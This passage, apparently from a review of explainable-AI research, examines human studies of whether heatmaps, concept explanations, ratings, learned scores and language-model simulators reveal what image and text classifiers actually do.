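For the main test, Fel and colleagues used the same three scenarios and the same procedure as the original study. One group saw the crops and the concept heatmaps, and another saw only the crops. A third saw concepts from ACE, an older method that cuts photographs into segments and groups those that produce similar activity. The table gives the Utility scores, with the best of the six heatmap methods for comparison:

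| Explanation seen in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, crops and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best ordinary heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

On images of huskies and wolves, people who trained with the full CRAFT display predicted the classifier's answer 94 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for Grad-CAM. People who trained with crops alone scored about as well as those who trained with Grad-CAM, so showing both what matters and where seems to help more than showing either alone.

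On leaves, CRAFT's advantage over gradient saliency was about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. On foxes, all three concept displays scored below all six kinds of heatmap. People who saw the full CRAFT display were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw no explanation.

This is nearly the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Showing people what matters helped most when the marked regions already looked different, and didn't help on the task that had prompted the hypothesis. The CRAFT group for foxes had only 22 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it shows no sign of the large one the hypothesis predicts.

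The comparison uses baseline and ordinary heatmap scores from the original experiment, but the people in the concept groups were recruited later. If these newer participants were worse at the task, the comparison would understate CRAFT's usefulness on foxes and also its success on huskies. The concept displays also gave people extra pictures, so some of the gain on huskies may come from seeing more examples of each answer. Showing another group random crops from the same photographs would have measured this effect.

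One defence of the hypothesis is that a crop of an ear shows what the network responds to but leaves the viewer to work out which property of the ear matters. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to put into words and suggest adding written captions. The caption "pointed ears" might have helped where pictures of ears did not. But the hypothesis would then be about a kind of explanation that nobody has tried on the foxes, and CRAFT's success on huskies would no longer support it.

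### Can people find a feature in a new photograph?

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used newer networks and measured how well people understood "where" and "what" separately. They studied single features inside a network instead of its final answers. They extracted these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. For most of the networks, the dictionary had 7,680 features, with 38 active at a time.

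Participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates a feature, nine photographs that also activate it, and a heatmap for each photograph. In the "where" task, they clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. In separate trials for the "what" task, they wrote a short description of the feature.

The click score compares the activation at the chosen point with the rest of the photograph's heatmap. If $p$ is the share of pixels at or below the activation at that point, and $p_\mu$ is the share at or below the average activation, a click above the average scores

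$$s = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}$$

For example, with $p = 0.9$ and $p_\mu = 0.6$, the score is 0.875. A click at the average level scores 0.5, and a similar formula gives clicks below the average lower scores, down to 0.

The researchers avoided multiple-choice questions because people can answer them by elimination. They ran a control experiment on an earlier test, in which participants choose which of two photographs activates a feature. When the researchers replaced the informative examples with photographs that activate the feature only moderately, people still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for one network and 54 per cent for another.

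The main study analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. It covered two supervised networks, trained on labelled photographs, and four foundation models, which learn from very large image collections for general use. Of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3 are self-supervised, so they learn from images without labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with text.

| Network | Learned from | Click score (%) | Fit of description to images | Agreement between descriptions |
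|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are similar in size, on all three measures. The smaller supervised network scored about the same as CLIP and DINOv3 on clicks, so the advantage of supervised training is less clear there. The test may also favour supervised networks, because they had learned to sort photographs into named categories and the features came from decisions about ImageNet categories, which are easy for people to recognise and name.

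Networks whose features people could locate also tended to have features that people could describe. Across the six networks, the click score's correlations with the two description scores were 0.84 and 0.82. These correlations use averages for whole networks, so they don't rule out a sharp division between "where" and "what" for individual features. The study includes some features that people could locate but not describe, and the reverse. Everyone also saw the same mixture of examples and heatmaps, so the study can't show how much it helps to add the "what".

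### Concentrated features are easier to grasp

The best predictor in the study was a property of the heatmaps, which bears on whether complexity predicts understanding. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* measures how concentrated a feature's heatmaps are with the Hoyer score. For a map $x$ of $n$ pixels, this is

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_i |x_i| \, / \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The Hoyer score is 0 for a uniform map and 1 for a map with a single marked pixel. On the 4 by 4 grid used earlier, four equally marked pixels score 0.67 whether they form a block or are in the corners. Like entropy and the Gini index, the Hoyer score does not depend on position.

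When a network's features were more concentrated, click scores were higher (a correlation of 0.91), and people's descriptions fitted the images better (0.99) and agreed more with each other (0.82). The agreement result is the most convincing because it depends only on what people wrote, while clicks are scored against the same kind of heatmap used to calculate the Hoyer score. But the study compared only six networks, so another difference between them could explain these results. It also asked people about features, so it doesn't show that concentrated heatmaps help people predict a classifier's decisions.

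### Making the network more like its users

In his thesis, Fel presents CRAFT as a move from "where" to "what", but also considers whether the network itself has to change. One way to change it is to align it with human similarity judgements, so that it treats two images as alike when people do.

The evidence on alignment is mixed. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a short conference paper, reports the click results for the same six networks, from 228 of the participants. Agreement with people on fine-grained judgements, about small visual differences, didn't predict click scores (−0.41, p = 0.42), but agreement on coarse-grained judgements, about broad categories, did (0.84, p = 0.04).

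The second result is fragile. When recalculated from the published scores, the ordinary correlation is 0.84, but the correlation of the networks' ranks is only 0.77, which isn't significant with six networks.

Changing the network itself gave a different result. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) compared DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on human similarity judgements. Among 119 participants, the median click score was 71.2 per cent for the original and 86.8 per cent for the aligned version. DINOv3, which had no such training, scored 78.1 per cent. The aligned version classified 77 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, down from 84 per cent for the original.

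The extra training helped even though it used fine-grained judgements, the kind that didn't predict click scores across the six networks. This may be because those networks scored much alike on these judgements, between 83.5 and 87.8 per cent, while the aligned version reached 95.5 per cent. The training may also have helped by making features more local, which the researchers noticed when they inspected them. The experiment shows that changing a network can make its features easier to find even when the form of the explanation stays the same. Nobody has yet tested whether it also makes the network's answers easier to predict.

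### Naming the concept may not be enough

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested explanations that use words to show what matters. They asked 125 people which of four scene classes a network had chosen for a photograph. Some participants saw a list of weighted concepts for each class. The list for "bedroom", for example, included "bed" at +4.2 and "coffee table" at −1.5. These participants ticked the concepts they could see in the photograph, and the software added up the weights for each class. Others saw ten example photographs for each class instead.

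When the list had eight concepts, the class with the highest total matched the network's answer 64.8 per cent of the time, while people who saw examples were right 60.0 per cent of the time. Individual results varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen photographs for which ticking the concepts perfectly would always give the network's answer, so the errors came from failing to recognise concepts. Participants found 72 per cent of the concepts present when the list had eight, but 57 per cent when it had 32.

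The named concept can also misrepresent the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network using two different collections of labelled images, and "dog" was among the main concepts for "corn field" with only one of them. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) describes a related problem, in which an explanation attributes a decision about a cat to "whiskers" but leaves out what made the network register whiskers. If blades of grass also make it register whiskers, the user learns a false rule.

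Results outside image classification are no more encouraging. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), explanations that combined several methods didn't clearly improve people's predictions for either kind of data tested. In Sixt and colleagues' study of Peekies and Stretchies, highlighted concepts misled people about which attributes mattered.

### Other reasons for failing on the foxes

Fifteen photographs may have been too few to learn the network's rule. Average accuracy on foxes with the six kinds of heatmap rose slightly over the three sessions, from 54 to 57 to 58 per cent, so longer training might have helped a little. But with CRAFT, accuracy fell from 56 to 51 to 49 per cent. Explanations didn't help even with more practice in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), a study of text classifiers. Participants could edit the training examples and watch how the classifier's predictions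 and explanations changed. Their own predictions on new texts were only slightly better than guessing, with or without explanations.

The fox network may also have no rule simple enough for people to learn. Its mistakes could depend on many small details that no list of concepts would capture, which would explain why heatmaps and concepts both failed. But people who saw only the network's answers were right 60 per cent of the time, more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they must have picked up some regularity. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* also found no benefit from explanations of linear models, whose rule is a weighted sum, so people can't necessarily learn to apply a rule even when its formula is simple.

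A third explanation, which fits the CRAFT results surprisingly well, is that participants relied on their prior beliefs about the animals. The instructions told them that the AI made mistakes and asked them to answer as it would. Someone who ignored this and named the true species would have scored 50 per cent, almost exactly what the CRAFT group scored in its last two sessions. The crops may have taught people what kit foxes and red foxes look like, making them better at naming the animal but worse at predicting the network's errors.

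Naming the species and guessing would both give 50 per cent, so the total can't show which one people did. Someone who names the species is right exactly when the network is right, while someone who guesses does equally well whether the network is right or wrong. Splitting the existing answers by whether the network classified each photograph correctly would show which happened, without new participants.

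## Can ratings, learned scores or simulated users replace tests of understanding?

Prediction tests take a lot of work to run. Colin and colleagues needed more than a thousand people to compare six kinds of heatmap on three classifiers. It would be much easier to ask people to rate how well they understand a model, to train a network to predict such ratings, or to have a language model take the test in people's place. Any of these could replace the test if it ranked explanations in the same order.

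### Feeling able to predict a classifier

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, measured felt understanding and performance in the same people. They developed a questionnaire of six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", each rated from 1 to 7, and gave it to 200 online workers who had just tried to predict a text classifier's outputs.

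The classifier judges whether restaurant reviews are positive or negative. It looks up each word's positive or negative score in a published list, adds up the scores and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. It decides using only these scores, so a heatmap of their sizes can't mark words that the classifier ignored. The classifier also makes regular mistakes that people could learn, such as mishandling contractions and calling "Wasn't good..." positive.

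Each participant studied 20 reviews with the classifier's answers, half of which were wrong, and then predicted its answers to new sentences. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw the size of each word's score as a heatmap, and a third saw the sizes as a bar chart. Three more groups saw the same displays but could also type in their own sentences. The last two groups saw no explanations and worked with a classifier whose word scores contained random noise. Each of the eight groups had 25 people.

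The noise made people significantly less accurate at predicting the classifier, but surprisingly, they felt just as able to predict it. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because nobody can predict random noise. Two of the sentences appeared twice among the examples so that participants could see whether the classifier answered consistently.

In an experiment by Schuff and colleagues, people who saw heatmaps rated themselves significantly more able to predict the classifier than people who saw bar charts of the same numbers (p = 0.01), but the form of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in accuracy. It also doesn't show whether the heatmaps raised people's confidence or the bar charts lowered it. A developer who relied on the ratings would choose heatmaps without any evidence that they help people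 predict better.

Across all 200 participants, the correlation between felt predictability and accuracy was only 0.05. Schuff and colleagues nevertheless report that felt predictability predicts accuracy in a statistical model that also includes trust and several other measures. People who felt able to predict the classifier also tended to trust it (a correlation of 0.56), and in the statistical model, people with more trust predicted it less accurately. So the associations of felt predictability and trust with accuracy may cancel out unless the analysis holds trust constant. Comparing average ratings for two explanations doesn't hold trust constant, so the correlation of 0.05 is more relevant to that comparison.

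Different ratings can also favour different explanations. People rated heatmaps higher than bar charts for felt predictability but significantly lower for trust. In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, trust was about equal for all three kinds of map, although the Grad-CAM group estimated the network's accuracy best.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that people may confuse knowing the subject with knowing the classifier. People can tell whether a review is positive, so they may think they know what the classifier will answer. In an earlier study, the researchers used an invented system that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, so that participants had no prior knowledge to rely on. How predictable the system felt did vary with how many examples participants had seen and how consistent its answers were. Ratings might therefore be more informative for tasks like the leaves than for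 huskies and wolves, which people think they can already tell apart.

Effort can also mislead people about what they have learned. Schuff and colleagues cite a study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. Similarly, people might give a low rating to a heatmap that takes work to read, even if they learn more from it. *Evaluating Explainable AI*, the 2020 study of combined explanations, found that people's ratings of whether an explanation showed the reason for an answer did not predict their accuracy.

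### Seeing a map and understanding it

A person may rate a map highly just because it is easy to see. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose a model called CUE that divides understanding an explanation into three steps, each supported by a property of the explanation: perceiving it (legibility), comprehending its content (readability) and interpreting what it shows about the AI model (interpretability).

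A viewer of the husky classifier's attribution map first has to see that the lower half of the photograph is red. The viewer then has to know that red means a large contribution, so the snow counted heavily towards "wolf". Finally, the viewer has to conclude that the classifier would also answer "wolf" for a husky in snow. Only this last step prepares the viewer for a prediction test, but the viewer could give a clear picture a good rating after the first step.

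Labarta and colleagues tested the model by changing only the colours of heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM and LIME. They showed 455 people the heatmaps in one of three colour scales, including Cividis, which is designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Participants with visual impairments performed about as well as the others but felt less confident. Cividis didn't close this confidence gap and sometimes widened it.

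According to Labarta and colleagues, these results show that legibility affects how understandable an explanation is. But the task was so hard that it could hardly show an effect on performance. Average accuracy was 51 per cent, while average confidence was 73 per cent. Participants gave the positive answer 70 per cent of the time when it was right and 67 per cent of the time when it was wrong. These averages imply that the positive answer was right in about half the cases, so guessing would have been about as accurate. The colours may matter more in a task that people can do.

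### Reading importance from coloured words

Viewers can also misread a map that they see clearly. A heatmap over text colours each word according to its score. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that lay people's judgements of a word's importance also depended on other factors, including word length, sentence length, how many explanations the person had already seen, and how the word's score compared with others in the sentence.

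*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeated the test with sentences from Wikipedia instead of restaurant reviews. It again found an effect of word length, and also found effects of capital letters, grammatical role and a sentence's position among the 150 that people rated. These effects also appeared when the scores were random numbers, so they can't be explained by long words mattering more to the model. Neighbouring words also influenced people's judgements.

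This is a problem for every score computed from the array alone. Two words with equal attributions contribute equally to the entropy and the Gini index, but a reader may think that one matters more. Faithfulness scores such as comprehensiveness have the same problem. They test the attributions and not how people interpret them, so a perfectly faithful array could still give readers a false idea of the model.

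The 2022 study also tested two corrections that compensated for the effects of word length and repeated exposure. If a correction changes the shades, the picture no longer shows the original attribution scores exactly, but people may read those scores more accurately. A faithfulness score computed from the corrected shades might still be lower.

### Adding a written explanation

Another way to improve a picture is to explain it in words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) gave a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, explanation graphics and some background information, and had it write a text for each graphic. The graphics covered seven scenarios and five explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and saliency maps. A total of 128 people rated graphics with and without the texts.

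Truss and colleagues found that the texts raised rated understanding by 0.35 points and rated trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. Ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and rose most among people with the least experience of such graphics. In their analysis, rated understanding mediated much of the gain in trust. But the same people gave both ratings, so a better overall impression of the page could have raised both.

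Participants in this study didn't have to predict a model's answer, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure understanding objectively. A fluent paragraph could raise both ratings even if it described the graphic incorrectly. A useful control would be a well-written text about a different decision. If it raised the ratings as much as the real text, the gain would have little to do with the model.

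The result therefore doesn't show whether the captions Fel and colleagues suggested would have helped people with the foxes. Captions would probably make people feel they understood the network better, but researchers would have to repeat the prediction task to find out whether people actually did.

### A network trained to predict ratings

Collecting ratings still takes time, so Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, trained a network to predict them. Their project, PASTA, consists of a large set of ratings and a score learned from it. The ratings cover 1,000 images of indoor scenes, everyday objects, cats, dogs, cars and monuments. The explanations come from 14 methods that produce heatmaps and six that produce lists of weighted concepts, applied to seven kinds of classifier.

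The collection contains 633,000 ratings, with five answers to each of six questions about roughly 21,100 explanations. The raters were 24 people in India aged 19 to 37, who received training and attended weekly meetings. Each would have given about 26,000 ratings on average. But according to the paper's appendix, each person was assigned 147 explanations, which would produce only about 21,000 ratings in total, so one of these figures must be wrong or refer to something else.

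Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how closely each explanation matched the one they would have given, whether they could trust it, whether it was easy to understand and whether people from other backgrounds would understand it. In the last two questions, they rated how much the explanation had changed after the researchers altered the image, first slightly and then strongly.

To score a heatmap, the software lays it over the photograph and passes the combined picture through a pretrained network that connects images with text, such as CLIP or SigLIP. A small second network takes the resulting list of numbers and the predicted class, and estimates the rating. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the software on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data. The table shows rank correlations between the SigLIP version's estimates and the most common of the five human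 answers. The last column shows how well a randomly chosen rater matched the same answer.

| Question | Learned score | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the rater's own explanation | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can be trusted | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Would be understood by people of all backgrounds | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Change after a slight alteration | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Change after a strong alteration | 0.20 | 0.79 |

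The score predicts ease of understanding only weakly. Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute this partly to lower agreement among raters on this question, but a single rater still matched the most common answer far better than the network did. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the rater's own vote presumably helped decide the most common answer, and they don't measure how well two people agree with each other.

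The score does best on the question about the rater's own explanation. That question measures plausibility and would count against a correct map of the husky classifier. Asking whether the explanation can be trusted doesn't solve this, because the raters couldn't check what the classifier had used. Their average answers to the two questions were nearly the same, 2.83 and 2.82.

PASTA's raters preferred heatmaps to lists of concepts on every question except the one about strong alterations. But in the prediction test on huskies and wolves, people did better with CRAFT's concepts than with any ordinary heatmap. The two results aren't directly comparable, because CRAFT showed concepts as image crops and heatmaps, while the concept methods in PASTA gave weights to named concepts. Still, a developer who followed the ratings might have dismissed concept-based explanations before testing them.

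### Ratings, faithfulness and complexity

In the appendix to the 2024 preprint, Kazmierczak and colleagues compared the ratings with scores computed by software. Their faithfulness score combines two tests, one that alters the regions a map marks as important and one that alters the rest. They ran it with four ways of altering pixels, including ROAD and black patches. They measured complexity with the Gini index, and also recorded how much each map changed when they added noise to the photograph. The rank correlations with two of the questions were:

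| Property of the map | Matches the rater's own explanation | Is easy to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, four ways of altering pixels | −0.05 to 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Concentration (Gini index) | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Change in the map under noise | −0.33 to −0.30 | −0.19 |

Faithfulness scores are almost unrelated to the ratings. Even the highest correlation, 0.08, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ranks. Many of these correlations are statistically significant, but only because the comparison includes thousands of maps.

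The pooled figures can understate the relationship, because the faithfulness score depends heavily on the classifier. Every method's average ROAD score was between 0.11 and 0.15 on ResNet-50 and its variant, but about 0.02 on the vision transformer and CLIP. Testing whether people prefer the more faithful of two maps would require comparing maps of the same decision by the same classifier.

The Gini index predicts ratings slightly better than faithfulness does. More concentrated maps got slightly lower ratings, even for ease of understanding, which is the opposite of what one would expect if simpler maps were easier to understand. Raters may have preferred large smooth blobs, which score as complex on the Gini index.

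Stability under noise correlated most closely with the ratings, although neither question was about stability. Smooth maps may change less at each pixel when the photograph changes, and people may like them for other reasons. Kazmierczak and colleagues consider even these correlations too weak to support a firm conclusion.

The same appendix compares the ratings with boxes that 15 of the raters drew around the parts they thought important. The total attribution inside the box had no noticeable correlation with the ratings, while the total outside the box, the total over the whole map and the entropy each had some correlation. People evidently don't judge a map only by how much of the expected object it marks.

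### What happens when a map is made to please?

A learned score can be used to choose among existing maps or to make new ones, and the two uses affect faithfulness differently. Kazmierczak and colleagues first used their score to choose the map with the highest predicted rating for each photograph, from those that existing methods had made for a ResNet-50. FullGrad, which combines gradients from several layers, produced almost half of the chosen maps. The chosen maps had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all maps, so by this measure, choosing by predicted rating did not reduce faithfulness.

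They then changed how RISE makes its maps. RISE weights each random mask by the classifier's score for what remains visible, and the new version mixes in the learned score:

$$w = \lambda \, S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1 - \lambda) \, S_{\text{class}}$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, this is ordinary RISE. When $\lambda$ is 1, only the predicted rating counts. The paper gives results for two photographs:

| $\lambda$ | Predicted rating, photograph 1 | Faithfulness correlation, photograph 1 | Predicted rating, photograph 2 | Faithfulness correlation, photograph 2 |
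|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 | 2.82 | 0.069 |
| 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 | 2.96 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 | 3.15 | 0.067 |

For the first photograph, a home or hotel interior, the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32 while the faithfulness correlation fell by two thirds. Kazmierczak and colleagues report that the map began to mark spurious regions and omit others. They warn that setting $\lambda$ to 1 ignores the model's real behaviour.

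In the formula, when $\lambda$ is 1, the classifier affects the map only through the label it has chosen. Suppose one classifier labels a photograph "wolf" because of the snow and another does so because of the animal's face. Both would get the same map if the random masks were the same, so a viewer couldn't tell from it which cue either classifier used.

For the second photograph, a Renaissance building, a map that ignored the classifier's scores had a faithfulness score of 0.067, almost the same as the 0.069 of a map built from them. In this case, the faithfulness score did not reflect the map's lost connection to the model. All the values are low and there are only two photographs, so neither example shows what usually happens.

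Selecting a map is safer than optimising one because every candidate still comes from the classifier. If people's preferences differ from the truth, selection can only favour the most agreeable existing map, whereas optimisation can create one that no explanation method would have produced. Selection can still go wrong. For instance, if one method marks the snow and another wrongly marks the wolf's face, people may prefer the map that marks the face.

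The score also favours large heatmaps, according to Kazmierczak and colleagues. MST-C instead favours maps whose strongest pixels cover a small area. Improving a method on one score could therefore make it worse on the other. Neither score has been checked against people's ability to predict a model's behaviour.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also used their learned score to predict how people would rate maps from CLIP models of increasing size, without collecting new ratings. The predicted ratings fell as the models grew for methods that use the network's internal activity, such as Grad-CAM, but not for LIME and SHAP, which alter the input. Background artefacts in the larger models' maps may explain the drop.

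*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) objects that PASTA judges explanations only from the human side, and proposes a score that also covers the machine side. A map unrelated to the model would then be less likely to score well. But combining the two sides requires deciding how much plausibility can make up for a loss of faithfulness, and a single total could hide the fact that a plausible map is unfaithful.

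### Telling raters what a good map looks like

Ratings also depend on the instructions. In *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2024) borrowed a measure from research on picture quality. A Mean Opinion Score is the average of several people's ratings from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). The researchers applied Grad-CAM and two methods based on the size of a network's internal activity, FEM and MLFEM, to 300 photographs that they had blurred, brightened, darkened or covered with noise. Thirty-one people rated the 900 maps, and the researchers excluded two people whose ratings differed strongly from the rest.

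MLFEM got the best average rating (3.24, compared with 2.92 for Grad-CAM) when the network had classified the photograph correctly. When the network was wrong, Grad-CAM was rated best, with 2.09 compared with 1.93 for MLFEM.

The instructions largely determined what counted as a good map. If the network was right, a good map had to mark the content that fitted the answer, and if the network was wrong, it had to mark something outside the true object. Raters following these rules would misjudge a correct map of the husky classifier, which uses snow to identify wolves. A map that marks the snow is correct both when the classifier recognises a wolf and when it mistakes a husky for one, but raters would have to call it bad in the first case and good in the second.

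Yu and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.61 between the ratings and Insertion and 0.44 between the ratings and Deletion, and describe both as limited positive correlations between human and automatic scores. The ratings did agree with Insertion. But a lower Deletion score indicates a more faithful map, so the positive correlation with Deletion means that people tended to give better ratings to maps that were less faithful by that measure.

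Both correlations could come from differences between the photographs rather than between the maps. Insertion and Deletion scores both rise when the network is more confident about the intact photograph. Networks are usually more confident when they are right, and the raters also gave much higher scores when the network was right. Comparing different maps of the same photograph would remove this effect.

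### A language model in place of the person

Ratings measure opinions, whether people give them or a network predicts them. Automated simulatability keeps the prediction test but replaces the participant with a language model, called the simulator. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) builds on the earlier ConSim method and examines how well this works for text classifiers.

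The procedure resembles the test by Colin and colleagues. The simulator receives a task description and 20 texts with the classifier's answers, either with or without explanations. It then predicts the classifier's answers for 20 new texts, shown without explanations. The score is the share of predictions that match. As in the animal tasks, the researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. Explanations count as useful if the simulator scores higher when the first 20 texts include them.

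Poché and colleagues tested word attributions, lists of concepts, and short written reasons as explanations. They used six collections of texts, such as film reviews and professional biographies, and four simulators with up to 15 billion parameters. For three of the simulators, the gains from explanations were small compared with the variation between experiments. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse pattern.

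The simulators scored above 0.7 on several collections when given only the task and the names of the classes, with no information about the classifier. Always giving the correct label would score only 0.5, so a simulator that reaches 0.7 must also match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes ($0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$). This may happen because the same ambiguous texts mislead both models.

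Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solve the original task and make little use of the explanations. For example, for a classifier that sorts biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" and listed it as evidence against that class. Another method described the main concept with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" and listed it as evidence for the class. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with both methods.

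Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier, even when its own answer differed, didn't help and generally lowered its scores. People may take a similar shortcut, which would explain the CRAFT results on foxes.

### Hiding the class names

One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator can't answer from general knowledge and must use the examples and explanations to infer what each label means. ConSim does this, and the differences between explanation methods become clearer.

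But an explanation can now raise the score just by revealing the hidden name. Poché and colleagues showed this by constructing an explanation that describes each class by its own name. If the classifier's answer is "surgeon", the explanation is "surgeon". This gives no reason for the classifier's answer, but the simulator can use it to identify the profession behind the anonymous label and go back to solving the task directly. This explanation scored higher than every real concept method.

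Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't be enough, because a word like "scalpel" would give away the same information. Poché and colleagues recommend including the empty explanation in every such test, so researchers can see how much of a score may come from leaked names. They also recommend using more of the classifier's mistakes, several simulators, and tasks too new or difficult to solve with general knowledge.

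Explanations helped most clearly on a difficult task, in which the classifier had to separate similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. But if a task is very hard, the simulator may have to guess with or without explanations, so difficulty alone doesn't ensure that explanations will help.

The simulators were small by the standards of late 2026 and answered without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might use explanations better, but they might also solve the original task better and so rely on the explanations even less.

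### What a simulator would have to match

Agreement among simulators doesn't show that they resemble people. Three of the four simulators gave the same answer about 85 per cent of the time, and ConSim's rankings of explanation methods were similar across simulators. But if they all solve the task directly, they will agree for a reason unrelated to how people learn from explanations. Poché and colleagues tested no human participants.

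A simulator that can process images could be tested against the experiment by Colin and colleagues. It would have to reproduce the differences people showed between methods and between tasks, including their failure to learn to predict the fox network from heatmaps. If the simulator learned to predict that network, its score would make the maps look more useful to people than they are.

A simulated user should be more accurate on the photographs that people find easy than on those they find hard, and an explanation should change its answers on the same photographs where it changes people's answers. Matching people's average accuracy isn't enough, because different strategies, such as guessing and naming the true species, can give the same average.

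A simulated user should also have trouble reading the maps that people have trouble reading. A language model that receives attributions as a list of words and numbers is unaffected by scattered specks, pale colours or long words that seem more important than they are. It could rate two displays of the same attributions as equally useful, although people read them differently. To test legibility, the simulator would at least have to work from the same picture as the participants, and researchers would have to check that blurring or recolouring the picture affects the simulator and people in the same way.

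Researchers can't check a simulator only against published experiments, because the results may be in its training data. For a fair comparison, they need to collect human results on new classifiers before they run the simulator, and keep those results private until it has finished.
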